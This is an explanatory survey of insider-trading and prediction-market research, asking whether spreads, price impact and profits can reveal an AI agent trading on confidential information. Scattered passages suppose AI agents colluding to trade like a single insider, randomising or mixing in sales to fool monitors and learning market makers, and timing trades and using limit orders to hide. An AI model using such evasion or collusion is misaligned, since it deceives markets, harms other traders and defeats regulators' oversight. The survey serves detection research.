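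Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that when competing insiders with the same information trade repeatedly, they trade so aggressively that they reveal most of it very quickly. As the time between rounds approaches zero, they reveal it immediately and price impact disappears. Vives adds that insiders who dislike risk reveal it even faster, because they want to trade before the price becomes more uncertain.

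AI agents that run on the same model and read the same confidential document would be in this position if each traded for its own profit. If they coordinated, they could trade like Kyle's single insider and reveal the information slowly. Similarly, in a model by Vives, one large insider can represent a cartel of small traders who pool their information.

Insiders with different pieces of information may hold back instead. In a 1996 model by Douglas Foster and S. Viswanathan, which Vives summarises, each insider has a separate noisy estimate of the value. An insider can interpret order flow better than the market maker because he can compare it with his own estimate. Trading aggressively therefore reveals more to his rivals than to the market maker, so each insider waits for the others to reveal what they know. The price reveals less when the insiders' estimates are less similar.

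Towards the end of trading in the simulations, the insiders' estimates become negatively correlated, given what the public knows, because the market maker has nearly worked out their average. If two insiders think the share is worth $110 and $120 and the price is already close to $115, one wants to sell and the other to buy. Their orders then partly cancel in the total, which is all the market maker sees. Vives also reports that in a continuous-time version by Back, Henry Cao and Gregory Willard, the price after some date is less accurate with competing insiders than it would have been with just one.

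*Strategic Trading with Asymmetrically Informed Traders and Long-Lived Information* (Foster and Viswanathan, 1994) models two insiders, one of whom knows everything the other knows and more. The less informed insider can learn about the other's extra information from order flow, and does so more accurately than the market maker. According to Vives, the better informed insider tries to limit this learning, and in rare cases trades against his own information to do so.

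### Insiders who have to publish their trades

The insider in Kyle's model never adds random trades to disguise himself. Vives explains that the insider takes the market maker's price impact coefficient, *λ*, as given, so a random change would only move his order away from its most profitable size.

This changes if the insider has to publish each trade before the next round. American law similarly requires company insiders to disclose their trades after making them. Because his orders follow the rule *x* = 100(*v* − 100), anyone who saw a published order of 1,500 shares could work out that the share is worth $115. If the market maker trusted that rule, she would move the price to $115 and stop reacting to order flow. He could then place a misleading order in the first round and trade unlimited amounts at the wrong price in the next.

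Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, found an equilibrium in which the insider prevents this by making part of his order random. In round *t* of *T*, the random part has variance *σ*²(*T* − *t*)/(*T* − *t* + 1). With ten rounds, 90% of the variance of his first order is random. The proportion falls to half in the next-to-last round and to zero in the last.

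Suppose there are two trading rounds, each with typical noise of 1,000 shares. The insider, who knows the share is worth $115, starts with an informed order of about 1,060 shares and adds a random amount, typically about 700 shares in either direction. He has about a 7% chance of selling shares he knows are underpriced.

In this example, disclosure still cuts the insider's average profit over the two rounds from about $8,800 to $7,100. Only half of his information is still private after the opening round, compared with 69% if he can keep his trades secret. Price impact (*λ*) in that round also falls, from 0.0046 to 0.0035, because the market maker knows that part of his order is random. A disclosure rule would therefore lower *λ* even if insiders knew just as much as before.

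The random trades hide what the insider knows but make his presence easier to detect. His orders now double the variance of total order flow in every round, so an observer who knows the noise level can apply the test to 20 rounds of trading on a single secret instead of needing 20 separate secrets. But the test only shows that someone is trading on top of the usual noise. The published orders look exactly like a noise trader's, so before settlement they identify a trader but don't show whether he knows anything.

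Insiders may have reason to randomise their trades whenever others can partly detect them. *Kyle Meets Friedman*, by Yan, Yang and colleagues, cites a model by Liyan Yang and Haoxiang Zhu in which fast traders pick up a signal of the insider's order, and the insider becomes more likely to randomise as the signal gets clearer. A monitoring system that published suspicious orders while an AI agent was still trading could also make the agent more likely to randomise.

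An insider may also trade against his own information even without disclosure. Vives describes a 2004 model by Archishman Chakraborty and Bilge Yilmaz in which the insider sometimes does this when the market is unsure whether he exists and many rounds of trading remain before the truth comes out. The insider who sells one contract to calm a suspicious market maker and then buys many more is in this situation.

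How much an insider randomises when he has to publish his trades also depends on what he expects to learn later. In Huddart and colleagues' model, the insider has all his information at the start. In Yan and colleagues' model, information arrives over time, and he saves it much as a household saves income. If he expects to learn little more, he randomises so that he can use some of today's information tomorrow. If he expects plenty of new information, he uses everything he has at once and adds no random trades. An AI agent that had to publish its trades but had a steady supply of fresh private information would therefore have no reason to randomise, and each trade would reveal what it knew at the time.

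## Does a market run by a scoring rule make an informed agent reveal what it knows?

Kyle's insider releases his information slowly because he profits from people who don't have it. Hanson's automated market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), uses a sponsor's money to pay traders for making the price more accurate. An agent that trades only once expects to earn the most by moving the price straight to the probability it believes, but agents that trade repeatedly can sometimes profit from hiding what they know. The LMSR also sets prices by a fixed formula, so its spread and price impact don't respond to informed trading.

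### Paying for an honest probability

A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the probability he reported and the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who reports probability *r* receives *b* ln *r* if the event happens and *b* ln(1 − *r*) if it does not, where *b* sets the size of the stakes. Both amounts are negative, so the sponsor also pays a fixed fee to make taking part worthwhile.

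If the forecaster believes the probability is *q*, his average payment, leaving out the fee, is:

*b*[*q* ln *r* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*)]

This is highest when *r* equals *q*, so honesty pays best. Economists call a rule with this property proper.

A sponsor who hired ten forecasters this way would have to pay each of them and might get ten different answers. Hanson has them share a single report that anyone can change. Whoever changes it receives the score for the new report and pays the score for the old one. Moving the report from *p* to *r* therefore earns *b* ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens and *b* ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. The scores in between cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first report to the last, however many people take part. If the report starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln 2.

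### The same rule as a market

The LMSR sells contracts instead of collecting reports. If traders have bought *y* YES contracts and *n* NO contracts so far, the cost function is:

*C* = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

A trader pays the amount by which his purchase raises *C*. The price of YES is e^(*y*/*b*) divided by the sum in brackets. The examples here set *b* to 100, as Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) do in markets for language models in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*.

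Suppose the price is 50 cents and an agent believes the event has an 80% chance. To move the price to 80 cents, it has to buy about 139 contracts (100 ln(0.8/0.2)). They cost about $92 (100 ln 2.5), an average of 66 cents each. If the event happens, the agent collects $139 and gains $47. If not, it loses the $92. The table compares this trade with buying fewer or more contracts.

| Price after the trade | Gain if YES | Loss if NO | Average profit if the chance is 80% |
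|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | $34 | $51 | $16.70 |
| 80 cents | $47 | $92 | $19.30 |
| 90 cents | $59 | $161 | $14.80 |

An agent that cares only about its average profit does best by moving the price to match its own belief, so an observer can read that belief from the price. Chakraborty and Das (2015) showed in *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents* that when traders dislike risk, the price becomes a blend of their beliefs. An agent that believes an event is 80% likely might then stop at 67 cents, and an observer would underestimate its confidence.

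### Why price impact carries no information here

In this market, buying one more contract raises the price by *p*(1 − *p*)/*b*, which is 0.25 cents at a price of 50 cents and 0.16 cents at a price of 80 cents. The organiser chooses *b* before trading starts, so the price impact is the same whether the buyer has read a confidential memo or is guessing.

The spread is just as uninformative. Hanson notes that it is zero for a vanishingly small trade. Larger trades have a spread because the price moves during the trade. Starting from 50 cents, someone who buys ten contracts pays an average of 51.25 cents, and someone who sells ten receives an average of 48.75. This 2.5-cent spread depends only on the current price, the size of the trade and *b*.

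Unlike Glosten and Milgrom's market maker, the LMSR doesn't adjust how far prices move to the share of informed customers. In their model, each purchase multiplies the maker's estimate of the odds by (1 + *μ*)/(1 − *μ*), where *μ* is that share. In the LMSR, each contract bought multiplies the odds by e^(1/*b*). With *b* at 100, the price moves as if the maker always assumed that one customer in 200 was informed, even if the true share is one in five.

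The LMSR also charges less than Glosten and Milgrom's market maker would. Their market maker breaks even by charging a price that already reflects the purchase. The LMSR charges an average of the prices before and after the purchase, and the sponsor covers the resulting losses to informed traders.

### Finding informed traders by their profits

After settlement, an agent's trading profits become the evidence of its knowledge. With the logarithmic rule, the agent's total profit divided by *b* is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the outcomes were under the agent's probabilities and under the prices it found. If *b* is $100, a total profit of $300 means the outcomes were e³, or about 20, times as probable under the agent's probabilities as under those prices. Hanson points out that only the logarithmic rule can both reward forecasters and evaluate them by standard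 likelihood methods.

An agent that correctly estimates an 80% chance on contracts priced at 50 cents earns an average of about $19 on each, so it needs about 16 independent contracts to reach odds of 20 to 1. An agent that knows the answers earns close to $69 on each and needs five. A trader without information who also bets as if the chance were 80%, when it is really 50%, loses an average of $22 on each.

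Profit from a single secret is therefore weak evidence. Even if the agent knew the answer for certain, its profit on one 50-cent contract can favour its probabilities over the market's by only a factor of two. If the prices were right all along, a trader has at most a 5% chance of reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 by luck, but as many as 50 of 1,000 such traders could do so. An agent can also profit by correcting another trader's careless mistake, which takes no private information.

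Galanis cites a 2024 study by Bossaerts and colleagues, who identified informed traders in real markets run by the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) from their trading behaviour alone. The informed traders were a small minority of participants, and only they earned the profits that an informed trader should earn under this rule.

### Market makers that learn from orders

An automated market maker can instead estimate the contract's value from its customers' orders, which makes the spread informative again. Das (2005), in *A Learning Market-Maker in the Glosten-Milgrom Model*, designed such a program for a stock whose true value occasionally jumps. The program assigns a probability to every possible value in cents and updates them after each order. In simulations, its spread widened sharply after a jump, then shrank quickly as informed orders revealed the new value.

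However, Das notified the program of every jump, though not its size or direction, and gave it the share of traders who were informed. A market maker facing an AI agent with hidden knowledge would probably have neither piece of information.

Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2012) removed the need for notice in *A Bayesian Market Maker*. Their program checks whether its most recent orders would be more probable if it were twice as uncertain about the value. If they would be, as is usual after a run of one-sided orders, the program doubles its uncertainty and its spread widens. The wider spread gives an observer a live warning that the LMSR cannot give, but some warnings were false alarms, because chance runs of orders in long quiet periods sometimes widened the spread although the value had not changed.

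Brahma and colleagues compared their learning program with an LMSR in 1,000 simulations of contracts worth between 0 and 100 points. With similar average spreads, the program made an average profit of about 2,100 points, while the LMSR lost about 2,500. The program's price was also closer to the true value, typically off by 2.9 points compared with 5.4 for the LMSR. But the program's losses have no upper limit. When a jump could take the value anywhere between 0 and 100, its worst loss was about 50,000 points, six times the LMSR's.

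*ZeroSwap* (2023) applies a similar approach to decentralised crypto exchanges, with a program that infers an asset's outside price from its customers' trades. All these programs make inferences from order flow, so an informed agent could try to mislead them. An agent trading against Brahma and colleagues' program might mix a few sales into its purchases to avoid the one-sided run that widens the spread.

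### When it pays to wait or bluff

An agent making its last trade in an LMSR has no reason to hide what it knows, because the trade can't affect its later profits. An agent that will trade again has to consider what others learn from its trade. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) found that such an agent's best strategy depends on how the traders' information is related.

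Sometimes each trader has separate evidence about a fact that is already settled. In Chen and colleagues' example, a factory has made a batch of products from either good or poor materials. A product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials are good and a 10% chance if they are poor. Once we know which materials the factory used, one customer's breakage doesn't help us predict another's, so the customers' signals are independent given the outcome. The signals partly duplicate each other, so whoever reports first gets paid for the overlapping information.

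In other cases, the pieces of information are unconditionally independent and jointly determine the outcome, as votes determine an election. One trader's piece may then be worth little until another trader reveals theirs, which makes it better to trade second. The table shows average profits in two simple markets when *b* is 100 and both traders report honestly.

| What the two traders know | Going first | Going second |
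|---|---|---|
| Each has run a separate test of the same fact, and each test is right 80% of the time | $19 | $13 |
| Each has seen one fair coin, and the contract pays if both are heads | $22 | $35 |

Chen and colleagues proved that when signals are independent given the outcome, honest trading at the first opportunity is an equilibrium, meaning no trader gains by deviating while the others stick to it. It is the only equilibrium if every signal is informative and different signals lead to different beliefs. When signals are instead unconditionally independent and someone trades more than once, honest trading is generally not an equilibrium. With such signals, a trader who can choose the order lets the other go first.

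Alice may also bluff. Suppose she trades in the two-coin market, then Bob trades, then she trades again. The price starts at 25 cents. If Alice's coin is tails, she knows the contract will pay nothing, and she can earn $29 by selling until the price is zero. Or she can act as if she had heads and push the price up to 50 cents, which loses her $41. If Bob also has tails, he moves the price to zero and she keeps the loss. If he has heads, he raises the price further, and she can then sell at the higher price.

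If Bob trusted Alice completely, he would raise the price all the way to $1, and her profit from selling would have no limit. Honest trading therefore cannot be an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues found an equilibrium for a version in which Alice's first trade must be either honest or the trade she would make with heads. With fair coins, she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. Bob allows for this, so when he has heads he raises the price only to 75 cents. Alice then makes $139 on her last trade, but this happens only half the time. Over both trades, a bluff earns $29 on average, the same as honesty.

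The possibility of bluffing changes what an observer can learn from the price. When Alice moves the price to 50 cents, the chance that both coins are heads is only 37.5%, because a quarter of such moves are bluffs.

If trading has no fixed last round, no equilibrium in markets of this kind reveals all the traders' information after a finite number of trades. As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose shrinking gains and losses by a fixed percentage each round, so that a trader who bluffs loses money at the full rate and earns it back later at a reduced one. Traders may still bluff, but in a two-person market the gap between the price and the right probability shrinks exponentially. However, the discount also reduces the reward for an agent that learns something late.

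An organiser can remove the incentive to bluff by giving each agent one trade in an assigned order. This works only if the agents care solely about their trading profits and have no stakes outside the market.

### When the price gets stuck

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, asked whether the price reflects traders' combined information by the close of trading despite such tactics. He studied an LMSR-style market and a version of Kyle's model. In both, several strategic traders each know part of the answer and have infinitely many chances to trade before the close.

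The answer depends on whether the contract is separable. A contract is separable if, whenever its payout is uncertain, at least one trader might have information that makes the current price look wrong to him. Ostrovsky proved that for a separable contract, the price in every equilibrium approaches the value that the traders would calculate if they pooled their information. For any other contract, there are some starting beliefs and some equilibrium in which the price does not approach that value.

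The argument considers an outsider who watches every trade and knows the traders' strategies. Her beliefs must settle as the close approaches. If they settled while the contract's value was still uncertain, then under separability some trader could expect to profit by moving the price, however late. In equilibrium, no trader would keep passing up such a profit. Ostrovsky did not prove that the scoring-rule market without discounting always has an equilibrium, so the theorem applies to any equilibrium that exists.

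A contract is separable if it pays in exactly one possible situation or if its value rises with the sum of the traders' signals. The two-coin contract is separable because it pays only if both coins are heads. Alice's bluffs can delay the price from reaching the correct value, but it gets there if traders have unlimited chances to trade.

The result no longer holds if that contract changes slightly. Suppose two agents each hold one fair bit, a 0 or a 1, and the contract pays $1 if the bits differ. Whichever bit an agent holds, the other is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the agent values the contract at 50 cents. If the price starts at 50 cents, neither agent has a reason to trade. Even if they repeatedly announced their beliefs honestly, both would always say 50%. Their two bits together determine what the contract will pay, but an observer has no orders, price movement or trading profits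 to examine.

This failure depends on the bits being exactly fair. Suppose the second agent's bit has a 60% chance of being 1. The first agent then values the contract at 60 cents if it holds a 0 and 40 cents if it holds a 1, so an honest trade reveals its bit and lets the second agent work out the answer. But with *b* at 100, the first agent earns an average of only $2 from this trade, while the second earns $67. Ostrovsky shows that, for almost all starting beliefs, the information still reaches the price in any scoring-rule equilibrium without randomised strategies. He doesn't settle what happens when agents randomise, as Alice does when she bluffs.

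Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, note that a small change in traders' private information can destroy separability. In their model, traders can buy extra information, and as its cost falls, prices come to reflect the pooled information for nearly all contracts. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found that even with separable contracts, prices can fail to reflect the pooled information if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that uncertainty. The market maker's starting price can then affect how much information the market reveals, which they also observed in an experiment. Galanis tested language models with separable contracts, so theory predicted that prices would reflect the pooled information if the models were rational.

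An organiser could also avoid the two-bit failure by listing a separate contract on each bit. Each agent would then know how one contract will settle and could profit by moving its price. But the organiser must already know which pieces of information the agents might hold.

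## Did these signals flag known insiders in stock markets?

Market makers on a stock exchange choose their own prices, so spreads and price impact can respond to informed trading there, which they can't do under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Testing whether they do respond is hard because ordinary market records don't show who knew what. Researchers have instead used legal documents that record the trades American law makes some investors publish and the trades of people the authorities accuse of insider trading. On days when these people traded, most of the standard signals suggested less informed trading than usual.

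### Spreads and price impact fell when insiders traded

Collin-Dufresne and Fos studied activist investors, who buy a large stake in a company to change how its managers run it. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a company's shares with this aim has ten days to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. The filing must list every trade the investor made in those shares over the previous 60 days. Until it appears, activists can legally trade on their plans, which other traders have no way of knowing. From ten days before the filing to the day after it, the shares beat the market by about 6% on average.

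Collin-Dufresne and Fos's 2012 working paper covers 1,725 filings from 2001 to 2010. The activists traded on about 15 of the 60 days and accounted for roughly a quarter of trading in the shares on those days. The shares beat the market by an average of 0.62% on days when activists traded and lagged it by 0.04% on other days, so the purchases seem to have pushed prices up. Yet price impact (Kyle's lambda), estimated from price changes and net order flow in five-minute intervals, averaged 12.35 on the activists' trading days and 16.85 on other days. In the version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted, Collin-Dufresne and Fos describe price impact on the activists' trading days as almost 30% below the sample average.

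The probability of informed trading (PIN) did no better. Estimating PIN takes at least a month of data, so the working paper compared the whole 60-day period with the same period a year earlier. The estimate was more than 10% lower while the activists were buying.

The working paper also describes a later case outside this sample. In spring 2012, Carl Icahn's investment firm bought about 7.5% of Chesapeake Energy. It paid an average of $15.70 a share, and the price averaged $17.52 in the month after it filed. The firm traded on only 18 days, and on those days a common measure of how far the price moves per dollar traded was 38% lower than on days it didn't trade.

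Illegal insider trades showed a similar pattern. A 2017 draft by Kacperczyk and Pagnotta describes 453 SEC cases involving 5,058 trades in the shares and options of 615 companies. (An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price.) Someone who bought when an insider did and sold just after the good news came out would have made more than 40% on average, usually in about a week. On the days insiders traded, they accounted for more than 10% of the trading in the company's shares and more than 30% in its options.

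Kacperczyk and Pagnotta compared each of these days with ordinary days a few weeks earlier, and adjusted for what was happening to similar companies. In the published version, they found that spreads were on average 10% lower in stocks and 20% lower in options when insiders were trading. Volume and volatility were unusually high.

Of the nine stock-market signals in the 2017 draft, six changed by a statistically significant amount when insiders traded, but only the day's price range changed in the direction that theory predicts. An observer can't fix this by treating narrow spreads as the warning sign, because spreads also tend to be narrow on busy days when nobody has private information.

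### Why insiders choose busy days

In Kyle's one-round model, doubling noise trading halves price impact and doubles the insider's profit, so an insider who can choose his day will wait for a busy one. Price impact will therefore be lower on the day he trades than on a quiet day. The price still moves just as far on average, because he trades twice as many shares at half the impact. This is how activists could push prices up while measured price impact fell.

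Collin-Dufresne and Fos found evidence that activists choose which days to trade. They were more likely to trade when volume across the stock market was high and when the market was falling, and one investor's purchases in one company are unlikely to cause either. Bradford Cornell and Erik Sirri suggested a different explanation in a 1992 study of insider trading before a takeover. They argued that the insiders' trading attracted other traders who wrongly believed that they were informed too, and that these traders made the shares easier to buy. This may also happen, but it can't explain why activists respond to conditions in the wider market.

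Insiders can also avoid paying the spread. In the models of Kyle and of Glosten and Milgrom, informed traders accept whatever price the market maker offers. A patient trader can instead place a limit order, which is an offer to trade at a set price that stays open for someone to accept. Suppose the market maker will buy a contract for 48 cents or sell one for 52. An insider who wants to buy can post a bid of 49 cents, and the next noise trader who wants to sell will sell to him rather than to the market maker.

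That order distorts two signals. It narrows the quoted spread from 4 cents to 3, and it makes the informed trader's purchase look like a sale. Researchers usually infer who started a trade from whether its price was above or below the midpoint of the quotes, and 49 cents is below the midpoint. Fos reports that activists used limit orders extensively, especially before their stakes reached 5%.

An AI agent could easily use both tactics. It can watch trading volume all day and leave limit orders waiting, provided its information stays private long enough.

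### When the information is about to expire

Insiders whose news comes out the next day have less freedom to choose when to trade, because they can't wait for a day with heavy trading. *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?* (Ahern, 2020) used illegal insider trades to test whether the signals work under this constraint.

A 2018 draft by Ahern covers 410 events at 312 companies, about half of them mergers or acquisitions. On average, 23 days passed between the original leak and the public announcement. The average was four days for the more urgent half of the events and 43 for the rest. For each event, Ahern compared days when insiders traded with other days before the same announcement, then checked whether the signals worked better when time was short.

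In the published study, Ahern found that absolute order imbalance and the effective spread reliably predicted insider trading when information was short-lived. Absolute order imbalance is the absolute difference between the numbers of buys and sells, divided by the total number of trades. The effective spread is twice the gap between the trade price and the midpoint of the quotes. When information was long-lasting, no measure he tested was reliable, including the bid-ask spread, order imbalance and Kyle's lambda.

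A signal that reliably predicts insider trading in this sense can still be poor at detecting it. In the 2018 draft, a rise of one standard deviation in the quoted spread was associated with a 0.6 percentage point fall in the chance that insiders were trading that day when the announcement was far off, and a 0.6 point rise when urgency was greater. Insiders traded on 4.6% of the days in the sample, so a change of this size would leave an observer almost as uncertain as before. The sample also included only companies where insiders were known to have traded at some point, so false alarms would be much more common in the market as a whole.

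Which measures predict best also depends on the details of the analysis. In the draft, the most robust measures included order imbalance and a measure of how often buys follow buys, but not the effective spread. Of the draft's eight versions of Kyle's lambda, only two still predicted urgent insider trading in the stricter test.

The clearest evidence that the spread can flag insiders comes from traders who had only hours to use their information. Between 2010 and 2015, a group of traders hacked several newswire services and read companies' earnings announcements before their release. Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022) used the scheme as a natural experiment in *Price revelation from insider trading*. They found that the hackers' trades caused 15% more of the earnings news to reach prices before the public release, and that market makers responded by widening their spreads, as Glosten and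 Milgrom's model predicts. In a 2019 draft, however, they reported that measures based on order flow failed to detect the hackers, although one such measure, order imbalance, was among the two that succeeded in Ahern's study.

The spread doesn't always widen when insiders face a deadline. In their 2017 draft, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta looked separately at insiders who received their tips within three trading days of the announcement and so had little choice about when to trade. Measures of trading cost were still lower on the days these insiders traded, though almost entirely in the shares of small companies. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta suggest that people with tips about small companies are more likely to use limit orders, which would narrow the spread even if they didn't time their trades carefully.

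### Do prosecuted insiders represent the rest?

Studies of illegal trading include only the insiders whom authorities caught. If regulators find insiders by looking for unusual market data, the cases will over-represent days when the data looked unusual. FINRA, for example, uses a program called SONAR to search news, company filings and market data for suspicious trades. A program that looks for high volume would tend to pick out days with narrow spreads, so it could produce Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's result even if insiders usually had no effect on spreads.

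Kacperczyk and Pagnotta tested this with two groups of cases that were less likely to have begun with unusual trading. The first came from whistleblowers, whom the SEC has paid for useful tips since 2010 and who may report a colleague without having noticed anything strange in the market. The second involved many companies, so trading in any one of them was less likely to have prompted the investigation. In both groups, the signals behaved much the same as in the other cases.

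Ahern adds that once investigators identify a trader, they use phone records, emails and interviews to find that person's other trades and contacts, so many of the trades in the data may never have triggered an alarm. In the 2018 draft, the results for spreads depended on whether FINRA was involved, but the results for order imbalance did not. The dependence for spreads suggests that regulators' software may use similar measures. The published study still includes the effective spread among the measures that hold up after it controls for biased sampling.

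These tests make it less likely that market surveillance created the results, but they can't show how insiders trade when no one ever reports or catches them. The activist study largely avoids this problem because the law requires the investors to disclose their trades whether or not anyone suspects them. But activists decide when to buy and, within the filing rules, when their news comes out, so they have more freedom to wait than most people with a tip.

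Evidence from Canada suggests that many insiders don't try to hide. *Insider Trading Under the Microscope* (2019) uses Toronto Stock Exchange records for 111 companies between 2004 and 2006. Brokers' systems automatically marked orders from company insiders with flags that other traders could not see. When these insiders traded on valuable information, they usually placed large orders for immediate execution, and prices adjusted quickly. They did not seem to wait for busy days. They traded more aggressively when several of them were active on the same day, as Holden and Subrahmanyam's model predicts.

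The study argues that prosecuted insiders may be unusually sophisticated, since many work in finance and know how regulators detect suspicious trades. In Toronto, too, trades by chief financial officers and financial-industry insiders produced weaker signals than those of other insiders. But most of the Toronto insiders were trading legally, so they had less reason to disguise their trades. The standard signals may therefore work best on informed traders who aren't trying to conceal anything, which would make them poorly suited to finding an AI agent that is trying to hide what it knows.

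### How the risk of punishment changes trading

Insiders who fear prosecution have a reason to hide from regulators as well as from market makers. *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, by Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, extends a model like Kyle's with a regulator who looks for abnormal order flow and can fine the insider. Without legal risk, the insider trades more heavily as the deadline approaches. When the expected punishment rises, he buys less and spreads his trades more evenly, which moves some of them earlier.

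They tested these predictions on more than 6,500 trades from 530 SEC investigations, using two changes in the risk of punishment. In 2014, a federal appeals court narrowed the law on insider trading, which mattered most to people who got their information second-hand. Their dollar trading volume then rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. The risk rose for traders in the Southern District of New York when Preet Bharara, who became known for pursuing insider traders, was its chief federal prosecutor. During his tenure, insiders there made up a smaller share of trading and acted on more valuable tips. The timing of trades shifted in the predicted direction after both changes, but the effect was statistically significant only for the court ruling.

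Enforcement therefore weakens, but doesn't remove, one of the better signals in Kyle's model, the burst of informed trading just before the news becomes public. In Ahern's 2018 draft, insiders were trading in about 5% of good-news events 40 days before the announcement and in about 30% during the last few days. Part of this rise may be because more people had heard the news.

Prices also reflected less of the insiders' information than the models suggest. By the end of the insiders' trading, prices had on average moved no more than 40% of the way to the value implied by the private information. In Kyle's model, the insider's trading moves the price halfway in a single round and all the way in continuous trading. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that prices reflected less of the information in cases with high legal risk, so the threat of punishment can make prices weaker evidence of what insiders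 know.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI agents. People face the fines and prison sentences, and an agent will trade more cautiously only if its instructions or training give it a reason to. An agent without such a reason might trade more heavily than a human insider and be easier to detect.

### Why a good model of insiders can be a poor detector

Known insiders behave much as Kyle predicted. *Becker Meets Kyle* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2019) found that most illegal insiders split their trades over time. Among those who did, the median trader used 71% of the period between receiving the information and its release. They also adjusted the size and timing of their trades to market conditions and to the value of what they knew. About a fifth did not try to split their trades, but they traded smaller quantities and so had less reason to worry about moving the price.

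An observer can't easily infer insider trading from price impact, because Kyle's formula assumes a fixed amount of noise trading, while a real insider can choose a day when there is more of it. The more skilfully he hides his trades in the noise, the less an observer learns from measured price impact. The 2017 draft of *Chasing Private Information* found that the signals were weaker when the insiders had more trading expertise.

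The direction of prices was a more reliable signal than the spread or price impact. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that daily returns matched the sign of the insiders' information, so prices revealed some of that information. This is much harder to see in a single stock. On days when activists bought, the stock beat the market by an average of 0.62%, but the median daily price change in Ahern's sample was 1.5%, up or down. Researchers could find the smaller effect because they already knew which days to average.

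The volume of options trading relative to share trading seemed more promising, and in the 2017 draft it was a reliable sign that insiders were present. But Ahern notes that sophisticated insiders may avoid options, because the SEC has treated purchases of certain short-dated ones as strong evidence of insider trading. The signal could become less useful as more insiders learn to avoid it.

A detector can learn to recognize informed trading from known cases instead of assuming that it always raises price impact or widens the spread. Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev (2024), in *Informed Trading Intensity*, trained a machine learning program on trades known to be informed. Its measure of informed trading rises before earnings reports, mergers and other news. They attribute its success to how it combines signals, since the meaning of one signal can depend on volume and volatility. This approach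 needs known cases to learn from, and a program trained on human investors could miss an AI agent that trades differently.

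## Do these signals work in prediction markets?

These signals are easier to test in prediction markets than on stock exchanges because every contract settles at $1 or nothing, so researchers can check which traders were right. Kalshi also records which side started each trade by accepting a waiting offer, which researchers using stock data usually have to guess. Bartlett and O'Hara used both features to study 41.6 million trades in 478,167 Kalshi markets up to March 2026. Price impact was higher in markets where insiders were likely, but spreads were only modestly wider. Very one-sided trading predicted losses for market makers. These results are averages over many markets and are much less informative about any single one.

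### Price impact where few people know the answer

Bartlett and O'Hara had no list of proven insiders, so they tested whether the signals are stronger in markets where insiders are more likely. They compared 15,516 single-name markets with 462,651 broad-based ones. Single-name markets concern one company or person, such as whether Tesla will reach a delivery target or whether an executive will say a certain word on an earnings call, and a few insiders may know the answer in advance. Broad-based markets concern things like inflation, the S&P 500 or the price of Bitcoin, where no small group is likely to know the outcome early.

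They estimated Kyle's lambda for each market from price changes and net order flow in five-minute intervals. Because prices must stay between 0 and 100 cents, a one-cent move means more near either end of that range. A rise from 50 to 51 cents increases the odds of YES by 4%, while a rise from 5 to 6 cents increases them by 21%. *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) accounts for this by measuring price changes in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and Bartlett and O'Hara do the same.

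They then separated lasting price moves from passing ones, using a method that Lawrence Glosten and Lawrence Harris published in 1988:

change in log-odds = *a* + *γ*₁ × (net order flow) + *γ*₂ × (change in net order flow)

Suppose traders buy 100 more contracts than they sell in one interval, and trading is balanced in the next. The *γ*₂ term raises the price in the first interval and lowers it by the same amount in the second, so its effect is temporary, while the effect of *γ*₁ remains. On Kalshi, the temporary effect was close to zero on average and statistically significant in only 7% of markets.

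Price impact was higher in single-name markets, and the estimated difference was almost 11 times its standard error (*t* = 10.88). After adjustment for volume and price, net purchases of 1,000 contracts would move a 50-cent price almost 3 cents further in a single-name market than in a broad-based one. The gap was smaller among the most active markets but remained significant.

That is strong evidence that the two groups differ, but it helps little in judging a particular market, because market type, volume and price together explained only 4% of the variation in lambda. Many single-name markets therefore had lower price impact than many broad-based ones.

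Lambda can suggest hidden knowledge where there is none. This measure of price impact was higher in weather markets than in single-name markets, although nobody can know tomorrow's temperature in advance. Bartlett and O'Hara explain that weather traders all watch the same forecasts, so a revised forecast leads many of them to trade in the same direction, which moves the price a lot in a thin market. These traders were often wrong. Weather contracts settled at YES 39.7% of the time after heavily one-sided buying of YES, compared with 65.8% after heavily one-sided buying of NO. A group of AI agents that all reacted to the same public forecast could also raise lambda without any hidden knowledge.

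An observer can filter out some of these cases, but only after the market settles and the outcome shows which order flow was correct. In single-name markets, correct order flow moved prices about 15 times as much per contract as incorrect order flow. But correct order flow also had more impact in weather markets, so this gap doesn't prove that anyone had private information.

### Why market makers stay

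Standard theory predicts wider spreads where informed trading is common. Using only trades within five minutes of a recorded quote, Bartlett and O'Hara found that traders in single-name markets paid about 0.7 cents more per contract, relative to the midpoint of the quotes, than traders in broad-based markets. The difference was about 1.2 cents when they gave busier markets more weight. The difference disappeared when they included trades up to an hour after the quote.

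Market makers nevertheless earned more in single-name markets, making 1.91 cents per contract compared with 0.82 cents in broad-based markets. The study counts anyone who posted an offer that another trader accepted as a maker, including ordinary customers as well as professional firms. The profit figures exclude fees and assume that makers hold every contract until settlement, which seems reasonable because Polymarket's records show that makers in comparable markets held 92% of their positions until then.

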